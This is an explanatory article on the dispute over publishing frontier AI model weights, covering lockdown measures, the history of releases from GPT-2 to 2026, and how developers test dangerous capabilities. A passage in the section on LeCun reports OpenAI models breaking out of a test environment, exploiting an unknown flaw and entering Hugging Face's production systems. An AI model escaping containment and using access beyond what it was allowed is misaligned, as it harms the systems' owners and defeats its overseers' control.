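# Whether frontier AI models are capable enough to be locked down, and the dispute between closed and open developers

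## What model weights are and what locking a model down involves

AI companies disagree over whether to share their strongest models. Some publish models that anyone may download and run. Others keep their models on their own servers, sell access to them, and sometimes hold back abilities that could help an attacker. Several companies do both. The dispute is sharpest over frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability at a given date. The central disagreement is over who may hold a copy of the file that contains a model's weights.

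### Weights

A large language model takes in a text, predicts which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next, adds that token to the text and repeats. The program code for this is fairly short. Almost all of the difference between a strong model and a useless one lies in the weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers the code uses in its calculation. The weights start out random. During training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later rounds of training, on sample conversations and graded answers, turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses certain requests.

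The result is an ordinary but very large computer file. Producing it takes a great deal of money and computing power, but copying it costs almost nothing. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run or change the model without help from the company that trained it. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can add abilities or remove refusals, because both are stored in the same numbers.

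### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Customers send requests through an app, or from their own software through an application programming interface (API), and receive only the model's answers. Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, compares this to renting a car without permission to look at the engine. Anthropic's Claude and most versions of OpenAI's GPT are closed.

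The developer of an open-weight model puts the file itself on the internet, often on Hugging Face, a website that hosts thousands of models. Anyone may download, run, examine and modify it. The developer usually does not release the training data or the training code.

"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight". In his Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), Lambert, a researcher who builds such models, reserves it for releases that include the weights, training data and code, so that others can repeat the work. His examples, such as EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo, come mostly from research groups. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, since the company publishes much but not all of their training data. An analysis of sixteen notable open models in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found none that came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative,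 which maintains the standard definition. Companies and newspapers still often write "open source" when they mean open-weight.

A download also comes with a licence. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which lets people use, alter and resell a model as long as they keep the copyright notice; Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss use the similar Apache 2.0 licence. Other developers write their own conditions, such as a separate contract for companies above a certain revenue, a required brand name or a list of forbidden uses. Lambert notes that courts have yet to test many of these terms. A licence is only a legal restriction, so the model still runs for someone who ignores it.

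### What a download gives its user

Meta's Muse Spark Open is a large, recent example. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), published on October 15, gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. The two numbers differ because the model uses a design called a mixture of experts, in which much of the network is divided into many smaller parts and a routing step selects a few of them for each token. The whole model has to sit in memory because the next token may need different parts, but the computer reads only a small fraction of it at each step.

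That design makes such a model practical to run on desktop computers. If each weight takes one byte, the file needs about 816 gigabytes of memory. Two Apple Mac Studio computers with the M5 Ultra chip and 512 gigabytes each can hold it. The chip reads 1.2 terabytes per second, so it can read the 42 gigabytes needed for each token in about 0.035 seconds. Reading all 816 gigabytes would take nearly 0.7 seconds, which is too slow for comfortable use.

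The hardware is still expensive. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) puts an alternative set-up of four 256-gigabyte machines at roughly $38,000. That is a lot for a hobbyist but not for a company, a university department or a criminal group with some money. People who cannot afford the hardware can buy access to Muse Spark Open from Together AI, Fireworks AI and other hosting firms, which run their own copies.

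Someone with the file on their own machines can run the model offline, without Meta seeing the requests or answers. Meta describes tests in which the model fixed bugs in an iPhone app and edited video entirely on the device. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that the owner can fine-tune the model on private data and that the licence also permits training smaller models from it. A business that earns more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Meta before selling access to the model as a service.

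Safeguards against harmful use include refusal training, filters that screen requests, monitoring that records who asked for what, and account bans. Of these, only refusal training is part of the weights, so only it is included when someone downloads the model. Meta gave Muse Spark Open an extra round of safety training for this reason. The other safeguards belong to a hosted service, and a person who runs the model at home has none of them unless they build their own.

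### Forms of lockdown

Lockdown covers the measures that stop people from copying a model's weights and keep its dangerous capabilities out of general use. These range from precautions that customers never notice to not offering the model to customers at all.

The mildest form of lockdown is security against theft, which takes nothing away from ordinary users. A developer encrypts the file containing the weights, limits which employees and programs can read it, vets those employees, and monitors the traffic leaving its servers so that nobody can copy out hundreds of gigabytes unnoticed. Security specialists grade these defences by the strength of the attacker they should withstand.

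Filters and monitoring on a hosted service restrict users only slightly. Separate programs check requests and answers for signs of, for example, weapons work and block the ones that match. Staff review suspicious patterns and shut down accounts. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported accounts after Claude was used in ways that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Everyone else can still use the same model, except for certain prohibited requests.

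Some abilities are useful to both attackers and defenders. The usual example is finding software flaws, which can then be exploited or repaired. Under trusted access, the developer blocks such an ability for the general public but allows it for vetted users, such as a company's security team. The developer then has to check who applicants are, decide which purposes are legitimate, and monitor what users do once they have access.

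Staged release holds back the model itself for a time. A developer might release a model first to a few outside testers, then to business customers and finally to the public, and can stop at any step. It can also release smaller versions first, or offer a hosted service before releasing the weights. Both open and closed developers can therefore use staged release, whereas filters and trusted access work only while the developer controls the machines running the model.

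The strictest option is not to release the model at all. The developer may use it internally or put it aside. A company can also delay training, before the model exists. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) describes a disclosure that Anthropic delayed the training of a powerful new model over security concerns.

Every stricter measure depends on security against theft. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without filters or vetting, and without waiting for its release. Unreleased models need protection too, because their weights are stored on a server.

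### Guarding weights and publishing them

A developer can decide whether to protect its weights from theft separately from whether to publish them. People often confuse the two questions because both concern who gets the weights.

If a developer keeps its model closed for commercial reasons but spends little on security, a competent intruder can steal the weights even though customers have no access to them. A developer that intends to publish its weights still has reason to guard them until its own tests are complete, and to guard any other models it does not mean to share. A company may also judge a model harmless and keep it closed anyway, because it makes its money by selling access.

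Theft gives one party a copy of the weights, probably in secret, and the developer may not learn of it for months. A developer that publishes the weights makes them available to everyone on a known date, after whatever testing it chose to do.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A rival can send a closed model a very large number of requests and train its own model on the answers, which gives it some of the closed model's ability. Securing the weights does not prevent this because the rival never needs access to them, so the developer has to look for the rival among its customers.

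### Why publication is final

A developer can open a closed model at any time by publishing its weights. Meta introduced Muse Spark as a closed model, and *Life After Llama* described this departure from the earlier Llama series at the time. Meta then published weights for Muse Spark later in 2026.

A developer cannot take back weights that other people have downloaded. It can delete the download page, but people who have copies can keep them and pass them on. As Shivam puts it, the developer can no longer monitor or restrict how people deploy the model. Legal terms do little to change this. According to Lambert, Google's terms for the first three generations of Gemma, its open-weight family, allowed the company to restrict use remotely. But Google cannot do this to a copy on a disconnected computer. It has since moved Gemma to the Apache licence.

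Correcting a flaw runs into the same difficulty. If someone discovers a phrase that makes a model answer requests it would normally refuse, the developer of a closed model can retrain it or add a filter, and every customer gets the fix with their next request. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a fixed version, but no one has to install it, and the people most interested in the flaw will keep the old file.

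Users of open models value this same permanence. A hospital or ministry that builds on downloaded weights can keep running them even if the developer raises its prices, changes its terms or goes out of business.

A company that withholds a model can therefore reconsider next month with better information, but it cannot undo publication. Before publishing, it also has to consider abilities that other people may discover or add later, through fine-tuning or better software around the model.

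### The developers and what they sell

| Developer | Weights of its models | Main sources of income |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Closed: Claude | Access to Claude, mostly paid by use; subscriptions |
| OpenAI (US) | Mostly closed: GPT; open-weight: gpt-oss | Business customers; ChatGPT subscriptions; advertising |
| Google (US) | Closed: Gemini; open-weight: Gemma | Advertising; cloud computing; access to Gemini |
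| Meta (US) | Both: Muse; open-weight: Llama | Advertising on its social networks; some paid model access |
| Nvidia (US) | Open-weight: Nemotron | Chips for training and running AI |
| Mistral (France) | Both | Model access and custom systems for companies |
| Moonshot (China) | Open-weight: Kimi | Model access; licence fees from hosting firms |
| DeepSeek (China) | Open-weight: DeepSeek | Model access |
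| Alibaba (China) | Mostly open-weight: Qwen | Online retail; cloud computing |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (China) | Open-weight: GLM | Model access; custom installations |
| Xiaomi (China) | Open-weight: MiMo | Phones, household devices and cars |

Anthropic and OpenAI's business is selling access to their models. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from companies that pay by the token, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports more than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year each. Anthropic's revenue reached about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the same quarter and had around 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The two companies count revenue differently, so the comparison is rough.

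The Chinese developers earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic. 张 (2026), in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, summarises a study by the research institute Epoch AI, which put the combined AI revenue of six of them, including Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, at about a tenth of the two American companies' total. Low prices and few paying users explain part of the difference. Open weights also let other firms sell the same product. On August 26, 2026, Z.ai published the weights of its GLM 5.3 Flash model and offered it at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where hosting firms compete for requests. A day later twelve competitors were selling it, and by September 15 there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22% in twenty days, while total use grew.

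Some developers now try to recover part of that money through their licences. NDTV's *Alibaba To Charge Big Users Of Its Next Open-Source AI Model* reports that Moonshot asks large hosting firms for up to 30% of what they earn from its Kimi K3 model, and that Alibaba planned similar terms for its Qwen3.8-Max, according to people familiar with the plans.

Nvidia, Meta, Alibaba and Xiaomi are less exposed because each has a large business besides its models. A free model may even help that business if the people who download it need chips or cloud computing to run it. Amazon, which sells both, introduced its first open-weight model late in 2026. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026) reports that Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, sees the same possible benefit but considers lasting revenue from it uncertain.

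## The two positions and how they have changed since 2019

Companies have a motive to favour open or closed models depending on what they sell, but that does not make their position right or wrong. Since 2019 the dispute has mostly been about timing. One side argues that models are not yet dangerous enough to restrict, and the other that protections must be in place before a dangerous model exists. For several years the two sides largely agreed about what the models of the time could do but disagreed about when to act.

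### The argument that restriction can wait

The "not yet" argument has three premises:

1. Current models add little to what a criminal can already do with a search engine, older models and ordinary software.
2. Open weights bring benefits today. Researchers can study the models, small firms can build on them, and users can keep their data to themselves.
3. If a later model proves dangerous, developers and governments can restrict it then.

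The conclusion is that nobody should restrict open weights for now.

In late 2023 Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and several colleagues presented an academic version of the argument in a policy brief for Stanford University. They held that the critical question is marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do. VentureBeat quoted their finding that evidence of such risk "remains quite limited". This is a weaker claim than saying the risk is small, although people often treat the two as the same.

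Defenders of the argument tend to say least about its assumption that restriction can wait. Waiting is safe only if someone notices a dangerous ability before the weights are public, and if a company policy or a law can take effect in the time that remains. Today's models could be quite harmless and waiting could still be unsafe, for example if restrictions take three years to prepare and the first clear warning comes six months before a dangerous model is published.

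The "not yet" argument, that models are not yet capable enough to be locked down, also differs from the argument that sharing even dangerous models is safer because defenders gain more than attackers. By 2026 most of the open side had moved to the argument about defenders, which, unlike "not yet", does not weaken as models improve.

### The argument that protection must come first

The precautionary argument has four premises:

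1. Publishing weights is irreversible.
2. If progress continues, some future model will give substantial help with a major cyberattack or a biological weapon.
3. Reliable tests, secure data centres and laws take years to build.
4. The first convincing evidence of danger may appear only once the dangerous model exists.

The conclusion is that the work of protection has to begin while models are still harmless.

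This argument does not depend on current models being dangerous, and in 2023 its best-known advocates said they were not. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, told VentureBeat that the open models of that time did not pose the risks he was most concerned about. Sella Nevo of the think tank RAND was not worried about current models either. He thought it plausible that models would matter to national security within two years, and that developers were not on track to protect their weights against the attackers who would then want them.

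This argument has its own weakness. Publishing any model is permanent, even a very weak one, so permanence alone would rule out every release. Advocates have to say which abilities make a model too dangerous to publish and how to measure them. Otherwise they can always claim that the next model will be the dangerous one, and no number of uneventful releases would count against their prediction.

### GPT-2, 2019

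In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could continue an opening for a page or more in passable prose, though it often took a few tries and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, and the mass production of spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. OpenAI withheld the weights, the training code and the dataset, and published only a much smaller model. It called this an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped write the announcement.

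OpenAI then released the model in stages. The February version was 8% of the full model's size and the May version about a quarter, according to MIT Technology Review. When choosing the May version, OpenAI considered how easily people could produce coherent text with each size, how soon other groups would build the same thing, and whether it could find signs of misuse. By August it had found no malicious use. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that OpenAI also knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model.

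OpenAI published the full weights of GPT-2 in November. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72 for a version half its size, so releasing the full version seemed to add little risk. But a team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse but could not be aware of every threat.

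Nobody found the feared abuse of GPT-2 within nine months, and in that sense it was a false alarm. But OpenAI had not predicted a catastrophe, and it wrote in August 2019 that the problems would grow with larger models. The fears of 2019 had been early, since by June 2023 two American senators could cite reports of malware, phishing and financial fraud produced with ChatGPT. ChatGPT was a closed model, so keeping its weights secret had not prevented the misuse.

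### The LLaMA leak, 2023

In February 2023 Meta tried a middle course with its LLaMA model, giving the weights only to researchers it had approved. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. That June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading members of the U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that they feared the model would be used for spam, fraud, malware, harassment and privacy violations. They reported that LLaMA would write a note in which a stranger posed as someone's son and asked for money, while ChatGPT refused. They asked what risk assessment Meta had done before sharing the weights and suspected that it had done no meaningful one.

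The senators accepted that openness lets outside researchers find flaws that a closed developer misses, and that it could keep a few large companies from dominating the field. But they objected that LLaMA would remain permanently available to criminals. VentureBeat reported that experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI when Congress was considering regulation.

Meta drew the opposite conclusion from the leak than the senators had, and in July 2023 it deliberately published the weights of Llama 2. Blumenthal and Hawley had been able to link only minor incidents to LLaMA itself, such as automated conversations on Tinder and a Stanford chatbot that its makers took down after it gave false information. But the kind of fraud they described is hard to count, because someone who runs a downloaded model at home leaves no record with Meta, and the victim of a convincing message cannot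 tell which model wrote it. The lack of serious reported incidents after the leak is therefore better evidence against spectacular harm than against a rise in ordinary crime.

Supporters of open models often compared them with open-source software, which many people inspect and which has a good security record. Heather Frase of Georgetown University told VentureBeat that the two differ because a flaw in open software mostly hurts the people who installed it, while a misused model hurts strangers, such as the targets of identity fraud. William Falcon, who ran the software company Lightning AI, thought the discussion had come too late because people already knew how to train models and the weights of many were public.

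### Yann LeCun on the limits of language models

Yann LeCun, one of the most cited researchers in the field and Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, gave a different reason for waiting, which was that language models are too limited for the larger fears to make sense. He told the Financial Times in October 2023 that the debate about existential risk was "very premature" until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. He said that regulating AI at that point was like regulating jet airliners before they were invented, which Gizmodo also reported. He suspected that leading companies wanted rules that would protect them from competition, and The Decoder reports that he called their claim to be the only trustworthy developers "incredibly arrogant".

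LeCun has held this view even as the models have become far stronger. In a talk at Brown University on April 1, 2026, he said that such systems fool people into thinking they are smart because they handle language well (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). A week later Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, saying the model could find serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers. LeCun dismissed the "Mythos drama" as self-delusion, according to NewsX.

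In June LeCun told a United Nations conference on open source that the dangers of AI in hacking and biological weapons were "very widely overstated". He said that language models mostly store and repeat knowledge, except in coding and mathematics, where they can invent a little and a computer can check the result. Belshaw (2026) published a transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI*.

The exception matters because breaking into a computer is largely a coding problem, and the attacker can usually check at once whether an attempt has worked. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's production systems. A model can do this even if it learns less well than a cat. LeCun's doubts have more force in biology, since someone still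 has to do the laboratory work and he considers language models poor at dealing with the physical world. The decision to publish a model's weights should therefore consider how useful the model is to a particular kind of attacker, not how intelligent it is in general.

### Two documents of July 2024

Zuckerberg argued for openness in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay he published with the Llama 3.1 models on July 23, 2024. He wanted developers to ask whether a model enables more harm than a person could do with information quickly found through a search engine, which is the marginal-risk test in everyday terms. He also made two arguments that do not depend on models being weak. If everyone had similar AI, he wrote, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to hold small attackers in check. He also doubted that closed developers could keep their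 weights from hostile states for long.

A week later the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the American president on communications policy, also advised against restricting open weights for now. President Biden had ordered a study of the subject the previous October, and the agency had received 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. The agency's press summary, NTIA (2024), confined the advice against restriction to "currently available systems". NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* adds that the government should keep the option of restricting some classes of weights later.

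NTIA took the assumption behind waiting more seriously than most who relied on it. It asked the government to collect evidence of risk, measure how long open models take to match closed ones, set thresholds, and be ready to act. But it acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, and that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had developed or released a model with a dangerous ability.

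Progress on those preparations was slow. In July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that the United States had no detailed safety standards for AI models and that the administration was still working out what they should contain. After two years, the country lacked the readiness that NTIA's advice depended on. The advice may still have been right for the models of 2024, but the delay suggests that preparation takes longer than the "not yet" argument allows.

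### Altman and Zuckerberg in 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an open-weight model that performed close to the best American ones at a low price. On January 31 a Reddit user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the company would release weights. Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at the company agreed and it was not the highest priority (Willison, 2025). Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) connected the remark to the shock over DeepSeek. OpenAI published its open-weight gpt-oss models that August and kept its strongest models closed.

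Zuckerberg moved the other way six months after Altman's remark. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a Meta letter about AI that would surpass human abilities, he wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read this as a sign that the company might scale back its openness. Meta did so for a time, releasing Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026.

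Neither man based his remark on a measurement of what a model could do. Altman made his after a rival's free model had embarrassed his company. Meta changed its position after it had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, as The Indian Express notes, and had invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI to rebuild its AI division. Both men may have meant what they said about principle or safety, but the timing makes their remarks poor evidence on whether models had become too capable to share.

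### The open letter of July 24, 2026

By the summer of 2026 Chinese open-weight models had become popular with American businesses, and reports suggested that some officials wanted to ban their use. On July 24 a group of companies and investors published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, led the effort. The published copy lists 25 names, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral, Palantir, Hugging Face, the security company CrowdStrike and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

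Much of the letter is about economics. Its signatories argue that open weights let a hospital or a small manufacturer use advanced AI without training a model or paying the highest price for every task. They expect competition to lower costs, and they want customers to be able to control their data and change suppliers.

On safety, the signatories write that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control after release and modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. They defend openness by arguing that attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability, not by claiming that open models are too weak to do harm. They add that intruders can breach closed models too, that outsiders may not notice when such models fail, and that reliance on a few of them creates single points of failure. Whether openness helps defenders more than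 attackers is an empirical question, but the argument becomes more urgent as models improve, while the "not yet" argument becomes weaker.

Two phrases in the letter still belong to the older position. The signatories warn against "premature restrictions", and they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The second demand fits badly with their own account of the risk. If nobody can recall the weights, a rule that begins only after a demonstrated harm can apply to later models but not to the one that caused it. That may be acceptable for fraud or ordinary malware, since societies learn from such losses and adapt, but it would not be for an engineered pandemic.

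### Amodei's reply

Amodei, who leads Anthropic, answered on July 27 in a statement on the company's website. He denied that Anthropic had ever asked for a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

He then distinguished two fears. The larger was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He argued that open weights have little to do with this, because the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and never shares. His other fear was that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that the models themselves would behave in ways their makers did not intend. He thought open weights could carry more of this risk than closed ones, but that forbidding American companies to use them would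 not help, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to plan such attacks.

Amodei proposed tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, action against the large-scale distillation of American models, and mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thought this possible because China has its own interest in preventing biological attacks.

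Amodei's statement overlaps with the letter more than the quarrel suggested. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen at least some kinds of competition and give customers control. He also agreed that the law should deal with distillation through targeted measures. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case, as the American vaccine programme during the Covid pandemic showed.

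The two documents still differ on the burden of proof. Huang and his co-signatories want openness to continue until someone demonstrates harm, whereas Amodei wants the developer of a very capable model to have it tested before release. He presents this requirement as neutral between open and closed models, and formally it is, but the same test result could affect them differently. If a model gave real help with a weapon, a closed developer could use filters or limit access to trusted users and still sell it, while an open developer would have to remove the ability from the model itself or withhold the weights. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable parts, which might make removal possible. However, he gives no pass mark and does not spell out what should happen to a model that fails. Those details would determine how close mandatory testing comes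 to a ban on the strongest open models.

### Companies on both sides

Two days before the letter appeared, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers in Washington about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed the letter over the following weekend. Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

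OpenAI's two actions can be reconciled. Its spokesperson had told Axios that advances in Chinese open models were "not an argument against openness" and showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. A company can want such a framework and still sign a letter that admits the risks and opposes only "premature" restrictions, because each signatory can decide when restrictions are no longer premature. The signature is therefore weak evidence of what restrictions OpenAI would accept on a model stronger than the ones it has published.

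Free models help Nvidia's business and hurt Anthropic's, which explains part of the division. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which large companies shape safety rules to keep competitors out. But OpenAI and Google also depend mainly on closed models, and they signed. A company's commercial interest is a better predictor of which arguments it will find attractive than of what it will sign, and it has no bearing on whether a virus is easier to make than a vaccine.

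### What false alarms and delays cost

Anyone who expected GPT-2 in 2019 or LLaMA in 2023 to cause visible disruption within months was wrong, and each such error makes the next warning less credible. The record is also good evidence about models of similar strength. If people have used one open model for a year without serious harm, releasing another that is no more capable is unlikely to change much.

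The record of past releases is much weaker evidence about a model that can do things no earlier one could. If developers had published thirty models, each with the same chance of causing a disaster, and none had caused one, that record would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a chance of almost 10% per release. In reality, each generation is more capable than the last, so the absence of disaster so far, whether due to luck or safety, is a poor guide to the next.

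Most people who made the precautionary argument in 2023 did not predict harm from that year's models, so the absence of such harm does not refute them. A fairer test is Nevo's forecast that models could matter to national security within two years. About two and a half years later, the American government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, as Axios reports. The government had flagged a security vulnerability, and Anthropic disputed its severity. The episode shows that officials had come to treat models as a security matter roughly when Nevo expected, though it does not show that they judged the danger correctly.

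Suppose a developer is deciding whether to delay publication by three months for further testing. Let *b* be the benefit that people would lose from the delay, *q* the chance that the testing reveals a danger grave enough to stop the release, and *H* the harm that stopping it would prevent. Publishing now is better if *b* > *q* × *H*. With invented figures, if the delay would cost users $100 million and the harm would be $100 billion, waiting is better when *q* is above one in a thousand. For a model no stronger than those already in circulation, *q* is close to zero, so delay is a waste.

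*H* includes only harm that would not happen anyway. If another developer is about to publish an equally strong model, withholding this one prevents very little. OpenAI was in this situation once five groups had rebuilt GPT-2. The benefit *b* is also easy to underestimate, because some of it is lost when research goes undone and small companies sign long contracts with a closed supplier. A delay can also continue after the reason for it has gone. Opponents of restriction fear that rules meant for one dangerous model would stay in force, and that companies protected by those rules would lobby to keep them.

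### Who still says "not yet"

By late 2026, few prominent defenders of the argument still made it in its original form, that current models add too little to matter. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, comes close. In an article published after the Hugging Face attack, it argued that the greater risk "right now" is what restrictions would do to innovation and liberty. It called the idea that open models are inherently dangerous misguided, and cited a January 2026 study that put them at more than 90% of closed models' capabilities. That figure supports the case that open models are useful, but it also means they can help an attacker nearly as much as closed ones can. The article also wrongly attributes the attack to Claude, when the models were OpenAI's.

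Huang keeps the word "premature" in his letter but bases his argument on defence and competition. Zuckerberg has shifted in a similar direction. In July 2026, The Indian Express reports, he complained that other laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", but his main objection was that a few companies would end up controlling AI. He developed this objection in an essay that August. A person can also doubt language models without supporting openness. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised the technology for as long as LeCun has, asked the Senate in May 2023 for a safety review before new systems came into wide use.

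LeCun is still the clearest proponent of the view that the danger is exaggerated, though he too now spends more time on who controls the technology. At a trade fair in Paris in June 2026, he objected even to the American government cutting foreigners off from Anthropic's closed models. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quotes him as saying "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." At the same event, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he accused Anthropic of lobbying to make open source effectively illegal and compared such efforts to past attempts to suppress the printing press.

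LeCun repeated the charge on November 22 and extended it back to GPT-2. He wrote that Amodei had always exaggerated the dangers "so that open models would be made illegal" and Amodei would stay in control. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* sets this beside Amodei's Senate testimony of July 2023, in which he called open source beneficial in most scientific fields and the risks of the open models then available relatively limited. He had also warned about where those models were heading. Amodei's public statements do not support the claim that he sought a general ban. LeCun could answer that a mandatory test would have the same effect as a ban if the strongest open models could never pass it.

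## How developers test whether a model is too capable to release

Huang and Amodei put the burden of proof on different people, but under either rule someone has to find out what a model can do before its weights are public. The large American developers use much the same process. They name a harm, set a level of ability that would make it more likely, measure the model with its safeguards removed, compare the result with what people already have, and decide whether to release the model.

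### From a feared harm to a decision

"Biological attack" is too vague to test. The developer has to specify who the attacker is and what they are trying to do, because a novice copying a known pathogen needs different help from an expert designing a new one.

The developer then sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it commits in advance to stronger protection. A company that waits until after training to set the threshold has a product to sell, and so has a strong motive to set it just above what the model can do.

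It is hard to measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon, because developers can't ask volunteers to try. The closest safe substitute is an uplift study, in which one group attempts a similar but harmless task with the model's help and another attempts it with only the internet. The difference in their performance is the uplift. These studies are slow and expensive, so developers rely heavily on written questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The data company Scale AI built it with the American government's AI testing centre. About thirty leading models got roughly half of the questions right, and the best got about 67%. The score alone doesn't show how much further a person would get in a laboratory with a model's help.

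Testers also have to get past a model's refusals, because a model scores zero on any question it declines, even one it could have answered. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's closed Muse Spark had a 98% refusal rate on one benchmark about biological weapons. That is reassuring about the hosted product, but it doesn't measure what the model could do for someone who had removed the refusals. If anyone will be able to change the weights, the model's underlying ability matters more than its refusal rate.

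If a test finds dangerous capabilities, the developer can keep the model on its own servers behind filters, retrain it without the dangerous knowledge, or shelve it.

### Thresholds at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, quotes the definition of High as capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Critical, in the framework's April 2025 version, means that a model creates new routes to severe harm.

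Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also separates help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with new ones. In earlier versions, Anthropic tied each threshold to safeguards and promised to pause development if it could not provide them. Under Version 3, in force since February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, and the policy relies more on published risk reports.

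Meta has changed its rules for releasing models more than once. Its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* set thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attacker to carry out a threat Meta had described. In April 2026, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* announced a stricter successor. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over the AI itself. By October, Meta was judging releases under a Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

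| Framework | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping a novice create a known biological threat | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Creates a new route to severe harm, for example by helping an expert make a new and highly dangerous pathogen | Safeguards already during development |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon | Stronger safeguards and security |
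| Anthropic, new weapons | Significantly helps skilled teams create weapons worse than past ones | Stronger measures still, but no unconditional pause |
| Meta, High (version 1.1) | Gives significant help towards a catastrophic outcome | No release |
| Meta, Critical (version 1.1) | Uniquely enables a catastrophic outcome | Development stops |
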